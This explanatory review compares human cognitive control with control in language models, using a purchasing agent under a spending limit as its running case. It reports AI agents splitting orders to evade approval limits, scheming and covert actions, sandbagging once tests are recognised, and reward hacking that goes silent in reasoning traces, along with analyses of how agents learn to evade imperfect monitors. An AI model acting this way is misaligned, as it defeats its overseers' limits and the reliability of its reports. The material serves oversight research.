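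Suppressing the old answer was therefore not enough, because the model also had to hold on to the new one. This is less like a brake on an impulse than like the theory of Botvinick and colleagues, in which control favours the ink colour over the word in the Stroop task, though the resemblance is loose. Wang calls the comparison with the Stroop task methodological. The experiment on opposites also can't explain why stronger habits interfered more with the other redefinitions.

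If a company's rulebook uses "confirmed" to mean "waiting for a manager", the word's ordinary meaning may make its purchasing agent more likely to send the order. The company could fix this more easily by changing the word than by improving the agent's inhibition.

### Working memory and the context window

As a store of information, the context window is a poor match for working memory. In another test Hou and colleagues used, participants study a list of 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each round. People recalled 7.2 words at first and gained about 1.5 per round. The models recalled 13.5 at first and did not improve. The list stayed in the context window throughout, so the models were doing something closer to copying from a page than remembering.

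*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights and found that they were better at repeating information than at manipulating it. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, far more than people can manage, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 83% when they had to repeat 15 digits in reverse. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models.

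People with larger working memories also tend to do better on other tests of executive function. De Langis and colleagues found no such relationship in models. All six models scored well below the usual human accuracy of 70 to 80% on a card-sorting test. Two reasoning models, which write a trace before answering, did better than ordinary models on the flanker task but not on card sorting. So a company can't assume that a model with a large context window will adapt well when a rule changes.

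Hou and colleagues asked more generally whether psychologists' categories, such as "working memory" and "cognitive control", help predict a model's test scores. They tried to predict each score from the model's general performance plus its scores on other tests in the same category. Using the categories did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well as the psychologists' categories. The study had only 13 tests, so the categories may still be meaningful for models. But the results give little reason to expect a model that does well on one "cognitive control" test to do well on another.

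#### Old values and new ones

The best evidence that language models have a human-like weakness concerns outdated information, such as an old spending limit that stays in the context window after the company has lowered it. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for the way old information disrupts memory for new information.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as a series of artists under "visual art", and asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values. Telling the models to ignore the old values barely helped. People also get worse at first, but their performance tends to level off, apparently because they can detach old values from a category.

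Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models to recall either the first or the latest value in a category. With 300 values per category, the models averaged 25% accuracy on the first and 3% on the latest. In every model, old information disrupted recall of new information more than the reverse. People usually show the opposite pattern on comparable tasks, although this depends on the details of the task. The imbalance was very small in Claude Opus 4.5, so it may be avoidable in language models.

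Newer models also cope much better with simple lists. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when each variable had 256 old values. The problem returned when models had to work out the current state from logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when they were given the current state instead of its history. This supports giving the purchasing agent only its current limits.

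#### What goes wrong inside

Guo and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts information from a model's activations, to check whether the models had lost the current value. When a Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. This somewhat resembles Diamond's finding that infants sometimes looked at the right hiding place while reaching for the old one. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

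Attention appeared to contribute to the errors. On the questions the model got wrong, its attention heads gave a larger share of their attention to the old values. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several families of open models.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports a different fault in how models perform the n-back task. People doing this task see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They often make mistakes on lures, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong position. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights, and they made the same kind of mistake.

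The models may err because attention falls on the wrong letter, or because information about other letters interferes with the answer even when attention falls on the right one. When the models missed a match, the most important attention heads favoured a neighbouring letter only 7 to 16% of the time. Gong then tried a remedy for each fault and measured the change in d′, which is zero for guessing and higher the better a model separates matches from non-matches.

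| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention | +0.05 |
| Partly erase the identity of the other letters | +0.60 |
| Erase an equally large but random part of the activations | −0.03 |

This strongly favours contamination. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) had also concluded, in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, that successful recall depends on suppressing irrelevant content. Many psychologists attribute human memory errors to similar competition from irrelevant content, so this pair comes closer than any other in the mapping to sharing a mechanism.

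The resemblance is still between fairly general descriptions. Gong found that when a model mistook a lure for a match, its attention usually did go to the lure, and Guo and colleagues improved answers by redirecting attention. "Interference" therefore covers more than one fault in models, and the remedy for one may not work for another. Psychologists must also infer much of what happens in people from their mistakes, whereas Gong could erase the competing letters and see what changed.

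Hu and Lewis caution in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that low n-back scores can also mislead, because a model may have misunderstood the task. Gong checked this by finding the N that best fitted each model's answers. This N differed from the correct one in 14 of 90 cases, all in small models on the harder versions, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the errors.

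None of these tests shows how many rules an agent can follow. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) comes closer by testing how many pairs of entities and obligations a model can recall without mixing them up. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights managed between three and six pairs, while a Qwen model with 3 billion weights reached the test's maximum. The paper needs further assumptions to infer from these results that a model would comply with the obligations it recalls.

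### Refusal

Declining a harmful request looks more like self-control than naming colours does, and researchers have made some progress in finding out what happens inside a model when it refuses. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations governed refusal. A direction is a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker, and strengthening this one made models refuse even harmless requests. Later work found that many directions could play this role.

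A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues distinguished between a model recognising harm and refusing a request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that the model represents harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at a later position. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Chen and colleagues found the same gap between judgement and action.

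Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, tried to describe the whole process in terms from neuroscience. They studied two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They grouped small features of each model's activity into "parcels" according to the tasks that activated them, and gave the parcels names such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation". Successful refusals were associated with more activity in parcels and connections that they link to negation, detecting risk and controlling whether to answer. Failures to refuse were associated with more activity related to planning and carrying out procedures.

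McDermott would have asked what the names add. Sun and colleagues tested them. Their descriptions were better than several simpler methods at predicting which new texts would activate a parcel, and changing a parcel's activity tended to change the output in the expected direction. The researchers also raised the smaller Gemma model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6% by adjusting the relevant parcels. The parcels therefore have some influence on refusal, regardless of their names.

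However, the results don't show that refusal suppresses an impulse. Sun and colleagues compared responses that refused with responses that complied, and estimated the connections between parcels from activity during those responses. A model writing "I can't help with that" might show more activity related to negation simply because the sentence is negative. Strengthening that activity could produce more refusals even if there were no competing response to suppress.

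A reasonable argument for comparing answering to an impulse is that developers usually train a model to continue text before they teach it to refuse, so answering could be the older habit. But Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without a reasoning trace must decide whether to refuse before it starts its response. That seems more like choosing between two responses than stopping one already under way. In the four reasoning models they studied, the trace influenced the choice, and decisions varied much less when the trace was fixed.

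Researchers could test the impulse account by measuring activity across the model's layers as it processes a request. If refusal resembles inhibition, activity favouring a helpful answer should build up first, then fall because refusal-related activity rises. If the two never compete, refusal would match human inhibition only in function, as something that can prevent a harmful response. Current evidence supports a match in function but does not establish whether the mechanisms are also similar.

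### Control of internal states

People can also regulate their own thinking, for example by keeping a rule in mind while reading an email. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a similar ability in language models. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech while the rest runs automatically.

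They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they estimated which activations make the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later. They could then look for words the model was ready to output but hadn't.

In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" appeared prominently in its activations but not in its output. When told to compute 3² − 2 instead, the model had "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and it silently chose soccer. After they replaced the activity for "soccer" with activity for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

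The model's control was far from complete. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction did, though less often than telling it to think about the concept. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it, so some of what looks like deliberate control may be priming.

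Gurnee and colleagues claim that several functions match, not the whole mechanism. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate input processors. Information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas the theory relies on loops between brain regions. It is also unclear whether concepts enter the model's workspace through the sudden, competitive "ignition" the theory describes in people.

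In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues set a harder test in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. In neurofeedback, people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it, and some have learned to control the firing of a single neuron. Baldelli and colleagues showed ten open models (9 to 32 billion weights) a score calculated from their activations and asked them to raise or lower it.

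When the models could write their own sentences, one shifted its score by 24 points on a scale where 100 points covered nearly the whole normal range. But another model of similar skill could shift that score about as much by writing the sentences for it. So a model could evidently do well by learning which sentences scored highly, without special access to its own activations.

To rule this out, Baldelli and colleagues made each model repeat a fixed sentence. They compared sessions that showed real scores with sessions that showed random ones, and calculated

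control = (real − random) when raising − (real − random) when lowering.

Three of the ten models showed some control after 30 turns, with differences of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The effect is real but very small, and none of the models reliably lowered safety monitors' scores when instructed to. Functionally, this only weakly resembles human neurofeedback, and nobody yet knows how the three models do it.

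The two studies are compatible because they gave models different tasks. Thinking about oranges involves a concept that a model can put into words, while most of the scores in the neurofeedback study had no obvious meaning. The studies also used different models. For a purchasing agent, keeping a spending limit active while reading a supplier's message would matter more than controlling an arbitrary score. But the agent could keep the limit active and still fail to notice a mistake and correct it, just as a model can have information about its own uncertainty without acting on it.

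Gurnee and colleagues found one way to make such concepts affect what a model does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the newly trained concepts in its activations removed most of the improvement. A company could try the same training with its spending rules and count how many forbidden orders the agent places afterwards.

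## Does more deliberation or self-control make an agent behave better?

An employee who embezzles for years needs a lot of self-control. She has to keep two sets of figures in mind, resist spending the money conspicuously and stay calm when the auditor calls. Inhibitory control evidently helps some people break rules without getting caught, although the compliance argument assumes that it makes people break fewer rules. Psychologists have tried to find out which effect is more common by giving people a chance to cheat for money.

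### Will and grace

*Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) describes two hypotheses. The "will" hypothesis is that people automatically serve themselves, so they need control to be honest. The "grace" hypothesis is that people are automatically honest and need control to cheat. If an employee has to fill in her expenses in a hurry, the will hypothesis predicts that she will pad them more than usual, and the grace hypothesis predicts that she will pad them less. The compliance argument holds only if the will hypothesis is true of most employees.

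This is hard to test because researchers usually can't tell when someone is cheating. If people earn money for predicting coin flips and somebody reports being right 90% of the time, she is almost certainly lying, but nobody knows about which flips. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, avoided this problem with a spot-the-difference game. Forty people compared pairs of pictures while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers told them that every pair had three differences and paid them 5, 20 or 40 cents each time they said they had found all three, usually without asking where. Half of the pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed money for those was cheating. The participants thought they were helping with marketing research, and none guessed the real purpose.

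On average, people cheated on 26% of their opportunities. Some cheated only once or twice, and a few cheated on all but one or two. They cheated more when the lie was smaller, on 36% of the pairs with two differences compared with 16% of the pairs with one. The size of the payment did not affect how often they cheated.

When frequent cheaters chose to be honest, they showed more activity in the anterior cingulate and in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region on the side of the frontal lobe that helps people hold back responses. Speer and colleagues then looked at individual decisions. In their statistical model, one extra unit of activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus changes the log-odds of cheating by

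0.422 − 0.382c,

where c is how many standard deviations a person's overall cheating is above the average. The sign changes at c ≈ 1.1, as these examples show.

| How often the person cheats overall | c | Effect of one more unit of activity on the odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | −1 | Multiplied by 2.2 |
| 26% of opportunities (the average) | 0 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| About 55% | 1.1 | No change |
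| About 78% | 2 | Multiplied by 0.7 |

More activity therefore went with more honesty only in people who cheated at more than half of their opportunities. In everyone else, including the average participant, it went with more cheating. Speer and colleagues conclude that control lets people override their moral default, which is how honestly or dishonestly they act when they aren't exerting control. If so, the will hypothesis is true of cheaters and the grace hypothesis of honest people.

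The reported effect is probably exaggerated, because the researchers chose the brain regions partly for showing this difference between cheaters and honest people, then tested for the same difference in the same 40 people. The scans also show only that brain activity and choices were correlated, not that control caused the choices.

Abe asked whether overriding a good default is the same process as overriding a bad one. In a follow-up analysis of the same scans, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*) trained a program to distinguish an honest person's decision to cheat from a cheater's decision to be honest. It was right 78% of the time, using only the pattern of activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus. One explanation they suggest is that cheaters have to suppress a desire for money, while honest people have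 to suppress a desire to think well of themselves. "Control" may therefore cover more than one process even in decisions about honesty, which would be consistent with the finding that people's scores on different inhibition tasks hardly correlate.

### Distraction, time pressure and stress

Experiments that make control harder give better evidence about causes. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had people privately roll a die and report the number for money while remembering a string of letters. Honest reports should average 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people reported 90 rolls each, and their average was above 3.5 whether they had two, five or eight letters to remember. But the average fell as the strings got longer, so people lied less when they had less attention to spare.

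Participants may have been more honest under the heavier memory load simply because lying paid less. They received the money for a roll only if they also recalled a letter correctly, which they did 95% of the time with two letters and 65% of the time with eight. An extra cent claimed by lying was therefore worth an average of 0.95 cents with the short strings and 0.65 cents with the long ones. Reis and colleagues removed this incentive in their second experiment by basing payment on overall memory performance. Participants were more honest under the heavier load in two of the three experiments, as the grace hypothesis predicts.

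Time pressure should also make control harder, but it did not significantly change the rate of cheating in a preregistered experiment by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. In the experiment, 764 people in China played an online die-rolling game, and half of them had to finish within 13 seconds. About 27% of the rushed participants cheated, compared with 25% of the others. The time limit was mild, though. People without one took 14 seconds on average, and the rushed group felt only 0.26 points more time pressure on a five-point scale.

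Cheng and colleagues also tested a theory that people cheat intuitively when the victim is abstract, such as a research budget, and are intuitively honest when the victim is a particular person. An earlier meta-analysis had found some support for this, but many of its studies relied on ego depletion and other methods whose reliability is now in doubt. In the new experiment, time pressure had no clear effect with either kind of victim. People cheated more when their gains came out of another participant's payment (30%) than when they didn't (22%), the opposite of what earlier studies had found.

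Reaction times don't settle the question either. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024), people judged which side of a square had more dots and had a financial incentive to answer wrongly. In ambiguous cases, the honest people took longer than the dishonest ones. Li, Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honest people needed more control, but the honest people might also have been slower because they were trying harder to count the dots.

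If the effect of control depends on a person's default, experiments should give mixed results, because one may happen to recruit more cheaters than another. But that explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers measure people's defaults beforehand. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) did this by first having 120 participants play the spot-the-difference game to see how much they cheated. Some participants then had to hold a hand in ice-cold water and count backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17 while an unfriendly experimenter corrected them. The rest had lukewarm water and easy counting. Everyone then played again.

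In the main analysis, which left out the most and least honest participants, both groups cheated on 43% of their opportunities in the second game, but the effect of stress depended on how much people had cheated in the first. Stress roughly doubled the odds of cheating for people who had cheated one standard deviation more than average, and reduced the odds by about a quarter for those one standard deviation below average. Stress impairs control, so this fits the idea that people with less control fall back on their defaults. This result is the best evidence for the moral-default account, although it comes from largely the same researchers as the scanner studies.

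The human evidence therefore doesn't support the general claim that the compliance argument needs. Some employees may follow the $10,000 limit through self-control, but others follow it without struggle and would need self-control to break it. A company that wanted honest staff would learn more from what its employees do by default than from how well they can override those defaults.

### Control as a capability

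A purchasing agent might be told to keep the shelves full and to get approval for orders above $10,000. An agent with poor control would try to submit a $45,000 order at once, and an ordinary guardrail would stop it. An agent with better control could hold back that order (inhibition), keep track of the limit (working memory), and switch to five orders of $9,000 (flexibility). All three functions would have worked well while serving the wrong goal.

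A simple model shows when extra control helps. Let d be the chance that the agent's default action follows the rules, and g the chance that its action follows them when deliberation decides the matter. If deliberation decides in a share c of cases, then

P(follows the rules) = (1 − c)d + cg.

More deliberation helps if deliberation is right more often than the default (g is greater than d) and does harm if it is right less often. Suppose the default is right 80% of the time and deliberation 95%. Raising c, the share of decisions made by deliberation, from 0.2 to 0.8 then increases how often the agent is right from 83% to 92%. But if deliberation mostly serves the agent's target, so that the agent follows the rules only half the time when it deliberates, the same change lowers that rate from 74% to 56%.

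Defenders of the reasoning loop can reasonably reply that Bandara and colleagues propose more than added control. Their agent deliberates about the company's rules, which should make g high. Good goals are also not much use without control. Diamond's infants, for example, wanted the toy but still reached for the wrong place. Similarly, an agent that "intends" to respect the limit but loses track of it halfway through a long job can do as much damage as one that never had that goal.

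This is a reason to want control in an agent whose goals are good, and it leaves the company needing some other way to establish that they are. Putting a rule in the prompt tells the model what the company wants. Whether the model's reasoning then serves the rule, or treats it as an obstacle on the way to the target, depends largely on how developers trained it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent earns a reward for finishing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Write R for the extra reward that breaking the rule brings, q for the chance of getting caught and L for the penalty. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever

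R > qL.

Suppose an agent earns 10 extra points by splitting an order and loses 50 if the monitor catches it, which happens one time in ten. The average penalty is 5 points, so the agent still gains an average of 5 points per split order. Baum argues that further training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Improving the monitor raises the chance of detection and may make the average penalty exceed the gain, but only for violations the monitor can recognise.

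The inequality describes what training rewards, which isn't always what a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A company would learn more about g from such measurements than it could from research on employees.

### Reasoning and honesty in language models

Researchers can test directly whether deliberation improves a language model's choices by having the same model answer with and without it. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., March 2026) did this with dilemmas in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and giving the colleague credit means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In another, a competitive gamer discovers a bug that would guarantee victory in a match with prize money.

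One study tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion weights. The open models chose either immediately or after writing 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoning of any length. Without reasoning, they favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases, and less often when they stood to lose more by it. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount hardly mattered.

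Yuan and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. They cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest, but it had no clear effect on the 764 participants in China, which weakens the contrast. The tasks also differed, because people were deciding whether to take money for themselves, while the models were recommending an answer to a hypothetical question and had nothing to gain. Nobody has shown that people and models respond to deliberation in opposite ways on the same task.

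Reasoning made the models more honest, but the arguments in it do not seem to fully explain why. If the models were following their arguments, a reader should be able to predict the decision from them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with reasoning traces from the largest Gemma model, half of which ended in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones. They cut each trace off just before it revealed the decision, leaving about 1,000 words on average, and had Gemini 3 Flash guess the ending. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and the decision to deceive could come as a surprise.

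The reader predicted deception for about 53% of the deceptive traces and only 3% of the honest ones, so a prediction of deception was worth taking seriously. The paper's description of 53% as no better than chance understates this. But a prediction of honesty didn't rule out deception. If a company had 1,000 traces, 200 of which ended in deceptive recommendations, the reader would flag about 106 of those 200 along with 24 honest ones. Of the 870 it passed, 94, or about 11%, would be deceptive.

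Yuan and colleagues think the arguments in a trace explain only part of the effect. They propose that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones, and that each sentence of reasoning, whatever its content, slightly disturbs the model, which can be enough to move it from a deceptive answer to an honest one. In support, they report that deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question, ran the model again or added random noise to its activations.

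Part of this evidence would appear even without any dips or valleys. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are honest and researchers run each dilemma twice. Changes from deceptive to honest should be as common as changes from honest to deceptive, because the order of the runs is arbitrary. But there are four times as many honest answers to start with, so a deceptive answer must be four times as likely to change as an honest one.

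Other tests in the paper avoid this problem by comparing equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases. In one, the researchers took pairs of traces that led to the same answer and moved in small steps from the model's activations at the end of one trace to those at the end of the other. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer held along every path between honest traces but failed somewhere on 16% of the paths between deceptive traces. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer held along every path of both kinds until the researchers added noise, and then the gap was only a few percentage points. The stability account looks plausible for some models, with stronger support in some than in others.

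It also fits two other results. Different models became more honest on largely different dilemmas, which would be odd if reasoning worked by uncovering a good argument that any model could find. And asking a model to reason made it more honest before it had written anything.

If the account is right, written reasoning seems to bring a model's unstable answer back to its default, whereas control, according to Speer's group, lets people depart from their defaults. Bandara and colleagues pair written reasoning with human deliberation in their mapping, but the two would then differ in function as well as in mechanism. A company would also need to know a model's defaults before it could be reassured by the result, because a model whose most stable answers were deceptive should become more deceptive the longer it reasoned. Researchers could test this prediction by training a model to prefer dishonest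 answers and repeating the experiment.

These dilemmas also differ from a purchasing agent's work because Yuan and colleagues measured what models recommend rather than what they do. They acknowledge that a model might act differently under stress. The models that Chen and colleagues tested show that a model can judge one way and act another.

### Training models to reason about rules

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes a method OpenAI used to train its o1 models to reason about safety rules before answering. The developers gave a model a request along with the relevant safety policy, and had it write out reasoning that referred to the policy before it answered. Another model selected the good examples. The developers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on those examples, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally,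 a model that could see the policy graded further answers, and the developers used the grades as rewards in training.

Guan and colleagues reported that o1 was better than the earlier GPT-4o at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both is a good sign, because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse at the other. Unlike the supermarket's loop, the method doesn't need the rules in the prompt each time.

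Those tests mostly involved answering requests, so they gave little evidence about whether an agent might act behind its user's back. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to that problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two models to reason about a short set of principles, the most important of which forbade covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

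| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold, but some serious failures remained. These figures measure the effect of the whole training procedure, including the examples and the rewards, so they can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

These results are also hard to interpret because the models' traces sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness made covert actions less common. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse once deployed. In one trace published by OpenAI, a model that is supposed to submit private survey answers to a safety board writes, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", and then adds that a hidden evaluation might compare its answers.

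A rough calculation puts a limit on how much this could matter, on the pessimistic assumption that the trained o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test. If it recognised 90% of the tests, its overall rate of 0.4% would imply a rate of 4% in the other 10%, still well below the 13% before training. For the training to have had no effect outside recognised tests, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of all the tests. Researchers can't easily rule that out by counting mentions in the traces, because a model might recognise a test without writing so.

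More training in reasoning can also make a model think more about the test itself. When the researchers further trained a version of the anti-scheming model to make it more capable, it reasoned more explicitly about the criteria and how to get a good score. In a test of deliberate underperformance, it often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and then did so.

### When developers penalise the reasoning

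In the last stage of deliberative alignment, OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the model that graded the answers, to avoid the risk of encouraging deceptive reasoning. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

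During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning traces would have seen the decline and concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

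Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. By the end there would be 126, and about 46 of them would be silent, roughly four times as many. The penalty would have reduced the number that the model openly discussed only slightly, from about 89 to 80.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalties. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk. It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

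Leaving an agent's reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. Baum argues that rewards can still favour motivated reasoning, because when a violation would increase the reward, the agent gains by talking itself into it. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked, and Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every other current model on a benchmark of this ability. We would call it self-discipline in a person, but it could make an agent's misbehaviour harder to find.

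The results from Google and from Yuan's group suggest that managers who review an agent's traces, as Bandara and colleagues want them to, should give more weight to a bad trace than to a clean one. A trace in which the agent plans to get around the $10,000 limit is strong evidence of a problem, while a trace that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If the company penalises agents for writing about ways around the limit, they may stop writing about them but still split orders to avoid it, and managers would lose a useful warning.

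The company can penalise the split orders, which appear in the tool calls whatever the trace contains. To find out why the agent placed them, it can change the situation and run the agent again. Anthropic does this when it investigates misbehaviour by models, treating the reasoning cautiously and also looking at how similar runs turned out. An agent might write that it placed five $9,000 orders because the supplier prefers small invoices. If it places a single $45,000 order once the company removes the approval limit from its rules, the limit was probably the real reason.

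## Do rules an agent applies to itself hold better than rules enforced from outside?

A company that catches its purchasing agent splitting orders to get around a spending limit can add software that blocks such orders, or it can try to get the agent to respect the limit on its own. Bandara and colleagues want agents that restrain themselves, and expect them to be as reliable as employees who have internalised a rule, even when nobody is watching and the rule doesn't explicitly cover the situation.

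### Accepted rules and policed rules

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people obey rules largely because they think the rules, and the people who make them, are legitimate. In a 2005 study summarised in Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*, Tyler and Steven Blader compared two ways of managing employees. Command and control relies on outside forces such as surveillance, while self-regulation relies on employees wanting to follow the rules. Both influenced how well employees kept to company policy, but self-regulation influenced it more. Employees were most likely to want to follow the rules when they thought the company treated people fairly, which Tyler calls procedural justice.

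A pattern like this doesn't show what causes what. A conscientious employee might both follow the rules and think well of her employer, without either causing the other. Researchers have argued most about this in studies of policing, where reformers hoped that fairer treatment would make the public more law-abiding. *The limits of procedural justice* accepts that people who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate, but reports little evidence that deliberate efforts to police fairly make people much more cooperative. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, were similarly unconvinced that fair treatment by the police reduces crime, and recommended more modest predictions about compliance with the law. But a thesis by Posch, which drew on a randomised trial in Scotland and several randomised experiments, concluded that procedural justice has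 a central causal role.

The claim about humans is therefore plausible but disputed. It is also broader than the one Bandara and colleagues need, because an employee who usually follows company policy may still behave badly when she is alone and faces a problem the policy doesn't cover.

### What the agent lacks

An employee who has internalised the $10,000 limit remembers it, accepts it and can reason about it, whereas the agent only reasons about it. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading "No genuine internalization", and their system compensates by supplying the rules again each time.

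That remedy doesn't justify the inference from employees. In Tyler's research, people are reliable because they accept the rule, and reasoning about a rule is different from accepting it. A resentful employee can work out what the limit forbids and use that understanding to get around it. Memory is also a problem, because if the software that supplies the agent's rules fails, the agent has no $10,000 limit.

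We could just as easily compare the reasoning loop to the close supervision of an employee. Her manager puts the rulebook on her desk before every order, makes her write down why the order is allowed, and files her explanation where other managers can inspect it. Most people would call that policing. If the agent is like her, the research on employees gives us a reason to expect fragile compliance, the opposite of what Bandara and colleagues predict.

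Training the rule into the model's weights, as deliberative alignment did with OpenAI's safety policy, would at least supply the memory. Bandara and colleagues object that such training makes compliance only probable, but so does their own loop. They also object that its effect weakens under attack and over long jobs, and that changing a rule means retraining the model. The objection about retraining is a good one for a spending limit, which a company may revise next month.

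A company could combine the two by choosing a model trained to follow whatever limits its employer states, and putting the current limit in the prompt. It is hard to say whether the model would then "accept" the limit, because people seem to come to accept rules partly through fair treatment, and nobody knows whether training produces anything similar. The company could still test how reliably the agent follows the limit. It could give the agent a tempting target, a plausible excuse from a supplier and a message saying that nobody will review the order, then count how often the agent still asks for approval.

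### Knowing what to do and doing it

All these proposals depend on the agent's judgement controlling its actions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a gambling game in which a player presses buttons that pay different average rewards, and has to discover which pays best. A good strategy gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + a bonus for buttons the player has rarely pressed.

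The player then presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion weights to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button it had scored highest only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the gap is large either way.

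When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it did much better and came close to the ideal strategy. Smaller Gemma models also explored and earned more after Schmied and colleagues trained them by rewarding good results. These models are old and small, and a greedy choice in a gambling game isn't a broken rule, but the result shows that a model can write correct reasoning and then immediately choose an action that doesn't follow it.

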